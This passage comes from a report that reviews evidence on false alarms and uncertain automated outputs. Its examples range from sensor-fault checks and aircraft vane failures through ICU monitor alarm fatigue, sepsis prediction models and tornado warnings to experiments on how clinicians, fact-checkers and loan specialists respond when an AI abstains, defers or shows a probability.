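2. The program compares the predictions with the readings and looks for unusually large residuals, using thresholds that adapt over short and medium periods.
3. It calculates how much each signal contributed to the anomaly.
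4. It applies rules about how the signals normally vary together, to separate falsified data from other anomalies.

The program detected the false data with more than 93% accuracy and less than 1% false positives, which is strong evidence that a self-check can catch errors that look normal when each signal is examined alone. It works because it uses the relationships between signals, and a recording of one signal soon stops matching the live readings of the others. If an intruder replaced all eight signals with recordings from the same period, those relationships would remain intact and the program would probably have much less to detect.

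The false positive rate might still be a burden in continuous use. A check that runs once a minute and wrongly rejects 1% of normal readings would raise about 14 false alarms a day. The results also come from one small reactor and from attacks that the researchers designed.

The fourth step is necessary because a large residual shows only that something unusual has happened. A test for unfamiliar inputs reacts to a broken sensor, an intruder and a rare accident because none of them resembles the training data. If the program withheld every unfamiliar reading, it would hide the accident along with the faults.

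### What an independent source adds

The difficulty can be put in terms of odds. Let $x$ be an extreme reading from one component and $y$ the reading from another source. If the two readings are independent once the cause is known, then

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid x,y)}{P(\text{fault}\mid x,y)}=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{fault})}\times\frac{P(x\mid\text{real})}{P(x\mid\text{fault})}\times\frac{P(y\mid\text{real})}{P(y\mid\text{fault})}$$

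When a fault and a real event produce the same reading, the middle ratio is 1. A more elaborate confidence score calculated from $x$ cannot change that, because $x$ does not contain the information needed to distinguish the fault from the event. The last ratio can be much larger or smaller than 1.

Suppose only 10% of an instrument's extreme readings are real and faults cause the rest. A second instrument gives a similar reading for 95% of real events and for 5% of faults in the first instrument. If the two agree, the chance that the event is real rises to 68%. But if half of all faults disturb both instruments, agreement raises the chance to only 17%. For this reason, missile-warning staff compare satellites with ground radars, which detect missiles by different physical means.

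If the second instrument is independent and disagrees, the chance falls to about 0.6%. The NASA team was in roughly this position when the South Pole station reported normal ozone. An independent source is persuasive whether it agrees or disagrees, so the team was right to take the station seriously and to keep the satellite data.

The independent source can be a different kind of measurement. Raab and Fezans (2024), in *Measuring the Angle of Attack*, tested three ways to check an A320's angle-of-attack vanes against other measurements. They used real flights in which the vanes worked properly, so any large difference would be a false alarm.

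One check on an aircraft's angle-of-attack vane calculates the angle from the aircraft's motion over the ground. It stayed close to the vane reading as the aircraft slowed almost to a stall, but because it ignores the wind, it was wrong by nearly 2 degrees during a turn in a wind of about 42 knots. Another check, which uses a model of the wing's lift, remained accurate in the turn but read almost 2 degrees too low near the stall, where lift no longer rises steadily with the angle. Because these checks fail under different conditions, a system that used both would be more likely to notice a frozen vane than one that used either alone.

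The remaining check compares how fast the vane reading changes with how fast the angle should be changing. Neither the turn nor the approach to the stall disturbed it much, and Raab and Fezans consider it promising. However, it may be too noisy to reveal a frozen vane at any one moment. In their figures, the true angle rose by about 0.13 degrees per second as the aircraft slowed, while the check fluctuated by up to 0.3 degrees per second even with a healthy vane. The software would have to add up the differences over many seconds to detect the fault.

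XL Airways 888T had an independent check of this kind on board. One computer calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another from the take-off weight and the fuel used. With two angle-of-attack vanes frozen, the results no longer matched, and a small display showed the message "CHECK GW", for gross weight. According to Albright's case study, the crew did not notice it. The message indicated only a weight discrepancy, so a pilot would have had to work out that it might mean a frozen vane.

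### Where self-checks work well

These accidents are a biased sample, because investigators rarely write long reports about flights on which a check worked. Raab and Fezans state that voting easily detects a single sensor's failure, and the two remaining sensors can then keep the aircraft's controls working safely. Single failures should also be far more common than double ones.

Self-checks work best on faults whose effects no real event could produce. A broken wire can change a circuit's electrical resistance in a way that no heart rhythm would, and a damaged file fails its checksum whatever the file contains. Such evidence is a much better reason to withhold a reading than an extreme value alone.

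Software can also detect errors that people miss. In another incident, the ATSB found that an aircraft's systems had detected incorrect airspeed readings that the pilots had not noticed. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers generated an alert to compare the three airspeed indications. But the message area was small, and engine alerts with a higher programmed priority pushed the airspeed alert off the screen. The busy crew did not reach it until the readings were correct again. By then all three displays showed the same airspeed, so the pilots concluded that the problem was with the angle of attack.

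## What false alarms do to the people who receive them

The main reason to withhold doubtful outputs is that false alarms may make people worse at responding to true ones. If that harm is large, a filter can be worth having even though it sometimes withholds a true alarm.

Suppose that without a filter, staff respond in time to a share $q_0$ of true alarms. With a filter, they respond in time to a share $q_1$ of the true alarms that still sound, but the filter loses a share $s$ of them. More emergencies get a timely response only if

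$$(1-s)\,q_1 > q_0$$

The winning real-time filter in the 2015 heart-alarm competition suppressed about 8% of the true alarms. If nurses had been responding in time to 80% of true alarms, they would have to respond in time to more than 87% of the remaining ones for the filter to help patients in danger. If they had been responding to 95%, the filter could only do harm, because even a perfect response to the remaining alarms would reach only 92% of the emergencies. The case for withholding alarms therefore depends on how much false alarms change people's behaviour.

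### Compliance and reliance

Compliance means acting on an alarm. Reliance means assuming nothing is wrong while the alarm is silent and getting on with other work. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. About 1% of the alarms from Axelsson's detector are correct, so its user has good reason to hesitate before acting on one. When the detector is silent, something is wrong only about once in a million cases, so the user has almost no reason to keep checking.

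*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students had to hold a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge was hard to read because they had to calculate its value and compare it with a safe range that changed every 30 seconds. One group had no help, and each of the others heard spoken alerts from an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses.

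Each student completed 80 trials, half of which contained a failure. The aid prone to false alarms caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. The aid prone to misses caught only eight and raised no false alarms. Both were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect. In the table, a higher detection score means the students were better at telling failures from normal trials.

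| Aid | Time to report a failure | Time to report it after a true alarm | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | no alarms | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 2.04 |

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect aid. They were also slower and less accurate than students with no aid. They still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so the false alarms mostly made them check the gauge first rather than ignore the aid.

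False alarms also reduced reliance, which the theory does not predict. Before any alarm or failure in a trial, the average joystick error was 243 in the false-alarm group, 182 in the miss group, and 131 or less in the other two groups. The false-alarm group's aid never missed a failure, so they had no need to watch the gauge while the aid was silent, but their attention seems to have drifted to it anyway. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the aid as generally unreliable.

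They also offer the number of interruptions as an explanation. The false-alarm group heard 72 alarms in 80 trials and the miss group heard eight, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of false alarms from the effect of frequent alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found a different pattern in student pilots, who complied less as false alerts increased but did better at their other task. The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is therefore stronger than the evidence that they harm performance on other tasks.

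Because the experimenters chose which errors each group would meet, the experiment is much stronger evidence of cause than a survey or a count of hospital alarms. But each group had only about eight students, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Misses were also unusually harmless. Students with the miss-prone aid could read the gauge themselves, and they accepted the aid's silence on only 5% of the failures it missed. A nurse in another room cannot read a patient's heart trace, so the experiment is poor evidence that a hospital should accept more misses to avoid false alarms.

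### Alarm counts in intensive care

Hospital staff receive far more alarms than these students did. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports that monitors for 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco produced 2,558,760 alarms in March 2013. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

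Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the monitor's leads, produced 45% of the reviewed alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

The share of alarms that were false varied greatly with the heart rhythm. It was 97% for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm, and 67% for asystole, but only 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. A nurse who learned from the more common alarms that nearly all alarms are false would be badly wrong about ventricular fibrillation.

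Some true alarms were no more useful than false ones. There were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for drug treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Another patient's heart rate hovered just above the alarm limit, and a persistent irregular rhythm kept triggering a separate alarm. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. Most of those alarms were not in doubt, so a filter that withheld only doubtful outputs would have let them through.

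Flags also add to the load. The monitors displayed 538,277 "artifact" messages, which mark a noisy heart signal. These were silent, but Drew and colleagues counted them because nurses notice them and have to decide whether to respond. If the noise continues, the monitor stops checking the heart rhythm and signals that it has stopped with a continuous tone like a foghorn.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded, so their figures cannot show that false alarms harm patients. The evidence of harm comes largely from individual cases. Drew and colleagues describe one patient whose death became public in 2010. Monitors had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. Such a case is good evidence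 that the problem exists, but it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

Researchers have not settled how strongly alarm load affects fatigue or how to measure fatigue, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses in Germany, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer. This is weak evidence against an effect, because the sample was small and the nurses who minded the alarms most may already have cut their hours or left.

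### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Several outside tests, including a prominent one by Andrew Wong and colleagues in 2021, found that it did poorly at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that in two county emergency departments, random alerts would have avoided false alarms about as well as the model did.

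The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of resources. Pausing alerts does more damage than responding to them slowly, because it removes every true alert along with the false ones.

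Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original model. The new version is better, but most of its warnings are still false. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version and that more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

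These percentages count each visit once, whereas the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted every score, sepsis followed within four hours for only 2% to 4% of those above the threshold. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap at three hospitals in the Boston area. Counting each hospital stay once gave about six false alerts for each true one, and counting individual predictions gave 24. The second figure is closer to what a nurse would experience if the software showed every alert.

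Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for this reason, and Wong and colleagues recommend it. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the model's ability to rank patients by risk fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. An early false alert could mute a later one just before the patient developed sepsis. The real loss may be smaller, since a nurse who had seen the early alert might already be watching that patient more closely.

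Other recent models also produce many false alarms. In *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness*, at most 21 of every 100 alerts were true. Yesil (2026), in *AI Triage Catches Deterioration But Triggers False Alarms*, summarises a review of digital triage tools for emergency departments. In the review's modelling, AI could prevent 12 to 38 missed cases of critical illness per 10,000 visits, but would add 45 to 120 false escalations. At worst, that is ten extra false alarms for each miss avoided, which seems worthwhile if the staff can cope with them.

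None of these figures shows how clinicians reacted. The model in Tuttle and colleagues' study ran silently, so no clinician saw an alert. Wong and colleagues tested live alerts but measured only the model's accuracy, which live alerts can distort because a doctor who sees one may order cultures and antibiotics, and these count towards the study's definition of sepsis. The emergency nurses who used COMPOSER left few of its infrequent alerts unanswered, which is some sign that staff tolerate false alerts when they are rare, but no comparison group received more alerts.

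### Tornado warnings and deaths

Tornado researchers can study deaths directly. In the United States, about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado appears in the warned area during the warned period. Forecasters track the false-alarm ratio:

$$\text{false-alarm ratio} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{false alarms}+\text{correct warnings}}$$

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. The result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods.

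This is the most serious evidence that false alarms lead to deaths, but it comes from comparing places. Simmons and Sutter adjusted for other differences, such as the strength of the tornadoes, but they could not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning. If tornadoes in some areas are harder to forecast and harder to survive for reasons the adjustments missed, those areas will have more false alarms and more deaths even if everyone takes warnings seriously.

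Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and warning time affect casualties about equally, so forecasters could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to give earlier warnings, or the reverse. They did not conclude that forecasters should withhold more warnings. US forecasters have since put more effort into avoiding false alarms. The false-alarm ratio has fallen since 2012, but so have the share of tornadoes they detect and the warning time they give.

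Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asking what they did during 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010. The interviews usually took place within a few weeks of the event. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to say they had taken protective action. The researchers estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of acting.

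People's estimates of how often false alarms occurred did not predict what they did. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of these areas more than half of all warnings were false. If false alarms did change their behaviour, it was not because they had kept an accurate count. The study could compare at most 17 different false alarm ratios, because everyone interviewed about the same event lived in the same county and so had the same ratio. Only 11% of the households that Trainor and colleagues tried to reach took part.

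Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States in 2016 and found no link between a county's false-alarm ratio and protective action. A rough calculation from their published results suggests that any effect was smaller than the one Trainor and colleagues estimated. Their data are consistent with the odds of acting falling by at most about half between a county where no warnings are false and one where all are. Trainor and colleagues' estimate, extended over the same range, implies a fall of 86%.

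People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had taken action. This may be because people who shelter at every warning have more reason to remember the ones that came to nothing. When Lim and colleagues asked how people felt after a false alarm, relief and gratitude rose sharply and anger did not. About 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to future warnings, although 38% said they would second-guess them. These stated intentions are weak evidence of how people will respond to future warnings.

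### Air traffic controllers who did not stop listening

Christopher Wickens, who helped run the joystick experiment, found no cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers. US controllers receive a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar tracks to study 495 of these alerts. Overall, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%.

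Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. In a companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens and his colleagues also found that aircraft came too close together no more often at facilities with more false alerts.

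Because the researchers recorded what controllers did in real work, these results are more realistic than those from a laboratory test or a survey. But they compared only five facilities, which could differ in traffic, training and staffing. A facility with many false alerts might also have especially careful controllers, which would hide any harmful effect of the alerts.

The finding may not hold where false alerts are much more common. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African control centre and judged 313 of them false. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of US conflict alerts for aircraft flying between airports were a nuisance, as were 91% of the warnings that an aircraft was too low.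 They based these estimates partly on how often controllers responded, so they could have counted a true alert that a controller ignored as a nuisance. Their method is therefore badly suited to detecting a cry-wolf effect.

### Why the results differ

The proportion of false alarms cannot explain the difference between the students and the controllers. In the joystick experiment, 44% of the alarms from the false-alarm-prone aid were false, compared with 45% of the controllers' alarms.

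A more likely explanation is that the controllers could see why an alert had sounded. They had a radar display of both aircraft and were usually following them already. The students had to work out the state of a confusing gauge before they could judge an alarm. Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers depended more on the alerting system but complied with it less, which fits this explanation. If so, the controllers may have kept responding well partly because they did not need the alerts much.

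Nurses are often closer to the students' position. The bedside monitors in San Francisco displayed only two views of the heart's electrical activity, while the reviewers had all seven and could judge 94% of all the alarms from them. In eight of the 51 false alarms for ventricular fibrillation, just one view was free of interference, and that view was often not on the screen. Showing it to nurses would help them dismiss false alarms without hiding true ones.

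The time and effort a response takes probably matter too, because a demanding response is worthwhile only if the alarm is fairly likely to be real. A controller can check an alert at a glance. But suppose a nurse cares for two patients during a 12-hour shift, and their monitors sound at the average rate in San Francisco. The nurse will hear 187 alarms, and spending one minute on each would take more than three hours. A nurse who has lost no trust or attention may still skip some of them, as a sensible choice between patients. Observers would probably call this alarm fatigue too, but a missed response is a cry-wolf effect only if it comes from a loss of trust.

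The tornado surveys offer less support for this explanation. Sheltering is harder for people in mobile homes, because official advice is to leave for a safer building. But Lim and colleagues found that they were about as likely to take protective action as people in other homes. The survey counted collecting supplies as protective action, so its results may not reflect the added difficulty of sheltering.

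Both explanations apply to AI programs that predict when an aircraft part will fail. Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* describes maintenance companies adapting their strategies to balance accuracy against risk. A mechanic usually has more time to check such a prediction than a nurse has to check a heart alarm. If a \$2,000 inspection reliably finds the fault and a failure in service costs \$100,000, inspecting is worthwhile when more than 2% of the alerts are real, which means fewer than 49 false alerts for each true one.

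Mechanics may have trouble learning which alerts were false. If they replace a part as soon as the program predicts a failure, nobody finds out whether the part would have failed. They may then think a correct alert led to a wasted repair, or that a false one prevented a failure. The company has to examine the parts it removes to learn which alerts were correct.

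## How people decide when the system abstains or states its doubt

A system that abstains openly leaves the decision to a person. Developers often test such systems on old records, using decisions people made without AI as a substitute for those they would make when the AI abstains. This takes few resources, but it assumes that telling people the AI has abstained doesn't affect their decisions. People might take the abstention as a sign that the case is hard and look more carefully, or as a hint that nothing is wrong. Those who favor adding a probability to an output similarly assume that people will use it sensibly.

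### Doctors who saw that a model had deferred

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the first assumption on 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients in nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a chronic lung disease. A patient can have any combination of these, and each has its own treatment, so clinicians made three separate decisions per case.

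The clinicians handled the first three cases alone. For the other six, an AI model gave each possible cause a score from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly chose 125 clinicians to see every score, including the wrong ones. For the other 134, the message "the model defers to you" replaced only the scores that were probably wrong. Those clinicians first had to confirm that a deferral was not a prediction that the patient was free of the condition.

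The table covers only the conditions for which the model was mostly wrong. The last two columns give the share of patients without a condition who would have been treated for it, and the share of patients with it who would not have been.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Unnecessary treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
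| Prediction hidden, with a notice | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to about the level without AI but did not reduce missed treatments, so its benefit depends on how bad a missed treatment is compared with an unnecessary one. Among 100 patients who need a treatment and 100 who do not, clinicians alone make 71 errors. Wrong predictions add 25, and hiding them removes 13 of those 25. That is about half of the added harm if both errors are equally bad, but only about a seventh if a missed treatment is five times as bad as an unnecessary one. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may well be the more harmful error in these patients.

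The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. The rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not, and diagnostic accuracy was the main outcome the researchers had chosen before collecting data. In the first version of the paper, diagnostic accuracy was 66% without AI, 56% with wrong predictions and 64% when the model hid them, so hiding them recovered most of the lost accuracy.

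Another weakness is that every clinician saw the cases without AI first, so the comparison with "no AI" is not randomized. Missed treatments rose by about the same amount whether the clinicians saw wrong predictions or a notice, which could partly be due to fatigue. However, misses did not rise on the conditions for which the model was mostly right, although there the clinicians had good predictions to help them.

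The researchers also used the correct diagnoses, which a real system would not have, to choose which of the model's 135 predictions to hide. They hid 28, about nine in ten of which were wrong. A real self-check would hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones. The study is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a hospital's doctors would become, but this does not weaken its finding about how clinicians respond to a notice.

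Even with the extra misses, the clinicians were more accurate overall with the abstaining model than without AI. On the 107 predictions that stayed visible in both groups, their treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% with every score shown and 83% with the abstaining model. Weighting the two sets of predictions by size gives an overall accuracy of roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with abstention. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would not notice which errors remain.

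### A deferral notice that helped

An earlier experiment found that telling people the AI had deferred to them made them more accurate. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online volunteers whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Any animals were often distant or partly hidden. The AI would have deferred to a person on all 80 photographs. Each participant saw 20 of them under each of four conditions, with or without the AI's prediction and with or without a notice that it had deferred.

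| | No deferral notice | Deferral notice |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% correct | 61.9% correct |
| Prediction shown | about 56% correct | about 59% correct |

The figures in the bottom row follow from the averages Bondi and colleagues published. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. On average, telling people that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by three percentage points, and showing them its prediction lowered it by more than two, so they did best with the deferral notice alone. Bondi and colleagues think the notice made people concentrate harder on difficult images, but they did not record how long people took, so this explanation is untested.

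Without a deferral notice, seeing a wrong prediction lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 points, while seeing a correct one raised it by 5.1. People and the AI tended to find the same images difficult. Most people already agreed with the AI when it was right, so its predictions could improve few answers. On the images it got wrong, people were close to guessing and easier to mislead.

This is weak evidence for hiding doubtful predictions in general. The researchers had chosen the images so that the AI was right exactly half the time, which made its predictions uninformative. Blackwell's theorem gives no reason to expect a benefit from uninformative predictions, and an ideal user would have ignored them. But the AI had been right on nine of the ten practice images, so the participants had reason to trust it more than its later accuracy justified. Doubtful predictions that were still right 70%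 of the time might have helped them.

### What fact-checkers did with a probability

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) studied predictions of every strength in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. In 2024, they paid people online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, then a leading AI model, supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true. The participants could search the web, but the model could not.

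In the first stage, 1,501 people checked 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. The researchers used these answers to estimate $V(x)$, the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing an AI probability of $x$. $V(x)$ reflects however people respond to the number, including misreading it or making less effort because of it. When the AI gave 50%, for example, people were right 62% of the time, so $V(0.5)=0.62$.

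The shape of $V$ determines whether hiding information helps. Suppose the AI gives some statements a probability of 24% and an equal number 81%. People were right about 73% of the time at the first value and 79% at the second, an average of 76%. If the system hides which group a statement belongs to, the best it can honestly report is the average probability, about 52%. There people are right only about 63% of the time. A curve with this property is convex, meaning that it lies on or below the straight line between any two of its points:

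$$V(\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2)\;\le\;\lambda V(x_1)+(1-\lambda)V(x_2)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of cases with probability $x_1$. If $V$ is convex everywhere, merging cases cannot raise average accuracy, so the system should show people the exact probability for every case it gives them.

$V$ need not be convex. If a confident prediction made people stop checking altogether, they might do better with a vaguer one. The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave 50%, but they lost less from this than they gained from better information. The estimated curve was close to convex.

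The curve also shows when the AI should decide alone. When the AI's probability is $x$, someone who followed it would be right with probability $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. The fact-checkers did worse than that when the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, and better in between. Agarwal and colleagues therefore tested policies in which the AI alone decided the cases where it was confident. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants checked eight statements under each of five policies.

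| Who decides the confident cases | What people see on the cases they get | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI | The exact probability | 74.9% |
| AI | The average probability for those cases, 57% | 74.7% |
| People | One of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% | 72.5% |
| People | The exact probability | 72.3% |
| People | The share of all statements that are true, 65% | 68.9% |

Hiding the AI's probabilities lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points when people decided every case. When the AI decided the confident cases, hiding the remaining probabilities lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Nearly all the useful information was in the confident predictions, which the AI had already acted on. $V$ is fairly flat in the middle range because a probability of 45% or 60% adds little to what a person can find with a web search.

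This is the best experimental support for withholding uncertain predictions, but the result depends on treating misses and false alarms as equally bad, as the researchers did. With that weighting, a 40% probability was too weak to be much use. In a cardiac monitor, a 40% chance that the heart has stopped is an emergency. A designer would have to estimate a new curve that weighted misses more heavily, and its flat region might lie near 1% or disappear.

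The experiment also never tested a notice of abstention. Even under the policies that hid the AI's probability, participants saw an accurate average. Agarwal and colleagues assume that only the probability matters, whatever words convey it, and they predicted accuracy to within about 1.6 points for all five policies. But they deliberately used the same kind of numerical message throughout, so their results are weak evidence of how people would respond to "the model defers to you".

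People used the probabilities badly mainly because they trusted their own research too much. First-stage participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. If they are right, showing the AI's doubt more clearly would have helped these fact-checkers little.

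As AI improves, people can add less to its accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues applied their curve to GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. On its own, it classified 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly. The best division of work would leave 14% of the statements to people, compared with about 45% for GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy to 86.7%. Having people decide every case while seeing the AI's probability would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These estimates come from the 2024 participants' behaviour, and people might learn to defer more to a model they knew to be better.

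### A yes or no that worked better than the full score

Loan specialists did better with less information in an experiment by Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025, *Calibrated Coarsening*). The 149 specialists, who had an average of 12 years' experience, approved or denied real loan applications whose outcomes were already known. Each made ten decisions without AI, ten with an AI score from 0 to 100 for the chance of repayment, and thirty seeing only whether the score was above a threshold, with ten decisions each for thresholds of 30, 50 and 70. Correct approvals and correct denials earned the same bonus.

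The specialists were right about 68% of the time without AI and 70% with the full score. With a plain yes or no at a threshold of 50, they were right 74% of the time and decided about 7% faster than with the score. The other two thresholds did not help: accuracy was 69% at 30 and 67% at 70. Approving every application would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI would have been right 82% of the time.

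Reporting only whether a score is above 50 is a garbling of the score in Blackwell's sense, so it cannot help an ideal user decide better than the score itself would. But it can help someone who gives the score too little weight. Suppose a loan applicant scores 60 and the specialist dislikes something in the application. A specialist who sees "60" may refuse the loan, although applicants like this one usually repay. "Above 50" also covers applicants who score 95, so on average it is stronger evidence than "60" and more likely to persuade the specialist to approve.

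The same vagueness is harmful if the threshold is in the wrong place. "Above 30" includes many applicants who will probably default, and "below 70" includes many who will probably repay. Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that the best threshold is approximately the point at which someone with only the AI's score should change their decision. With equal bonuses, that point is 50. For an alarm where a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, it would be about 1%, and a threshold of 50 would lead people to ignore real emergencies.

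The two tasks differed, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the one from the fact-checkers. The AI had all the information in the loan application, so the specialists' own reading added nothing and they did best when they followed the AI. The fact-checkers could find evidence that GPT-4o lacked. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a yes or no would also have been the best signal in their own experiment if the aim had been to make people follow the AI. For the fact-checkers, three levels of probability worked as well as the exact number. Both experiments suggest that a display can leave out a lot of detail without making decisions much worse, as long as the designer picks the cut-offs carefully.

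The specialists disagreed about what they wanted. When offered a choice at the end, 69 chose the full score, 45 chose a yes or no, and 35 chose no AI. About half of those who had done best with a yes or no still preferred the score. Asking users which display they like is therefore a poor way to find out which one improves their decisions.

### Graded alarms and weather forecasts

Alarm designers have long tried likelihood alarms, which have several levels, such as "possible" and "likely", and so fall between a plain alarm and an exact probability. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested them in 1988 with people who did a tracking task while watching a four-part numerical display for a signal. The likelihood alarms helped participants divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their attentional load.

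A graded alarm helps operators see which alarms deserve a quick response. Suppose a detector gives 100 alarms, of which 10 are real. If the alarms all look the same, each has a 10% chance of being real, and a busy operator can only answer them all or skip some at random. Now suppose the system marks 20 of them "likely", including eight of the real ones, and 80 "possible", including the other two. An operator who answers only the "likely" alarms catches eight real events and responds to 12 false alarms. Answering every alarm would catch the other two events but mean responding to 90 false alarms.

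The operator now has a reason to ignore the other 80 alarms, the "possible" group, which contains 78 false alarms and two real ones. Ignoring them is sensible only if a miss is less than 39 times as bad as a wasted response. If a miss is worse than that, the lower level may in practice filter out real alarms, even though the system passed them all on. Experiments with graded alarms have found this kind of selective response. In one set of tasks, people with likelihood information responded to fewer alarms overall but to more of the true ones, especially under a heavy workload.

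Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared plain and graded alarms in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), where some participants could also check the raw data behind an alarm. With graded alarms, people trusted the system more and did better both at judging alarms and at their other task. Being able to check the data improved their judgments with either kind of alarm, but checking took attention away from the other task only with plain alarms. Graded alarms with access to the data worked best, presumably because the levels showed people which alarms were worth checking.

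In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey later varied the mix of alert levels and the effort needed to check an alert, both of which matter in practice. A nurse who can see a patient's blood pressure next to the alarm can check it in a second, while a technician who has to drive to a pumping station will rely much more on the alert level.

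False alarms do harm even when alarms are graded. In four experiments with a cockpit display of nearby aircraft, Colcombe compared alerts with two and three stages. Participants did worse on a tracking task and a memory task when the system gave more false alarms. Adding a third stage did not offset the harm from a lower alert threshold. A designer who lowers the threshold because the extra alerts carry a "possible" label may therefore still add to the interruptions.

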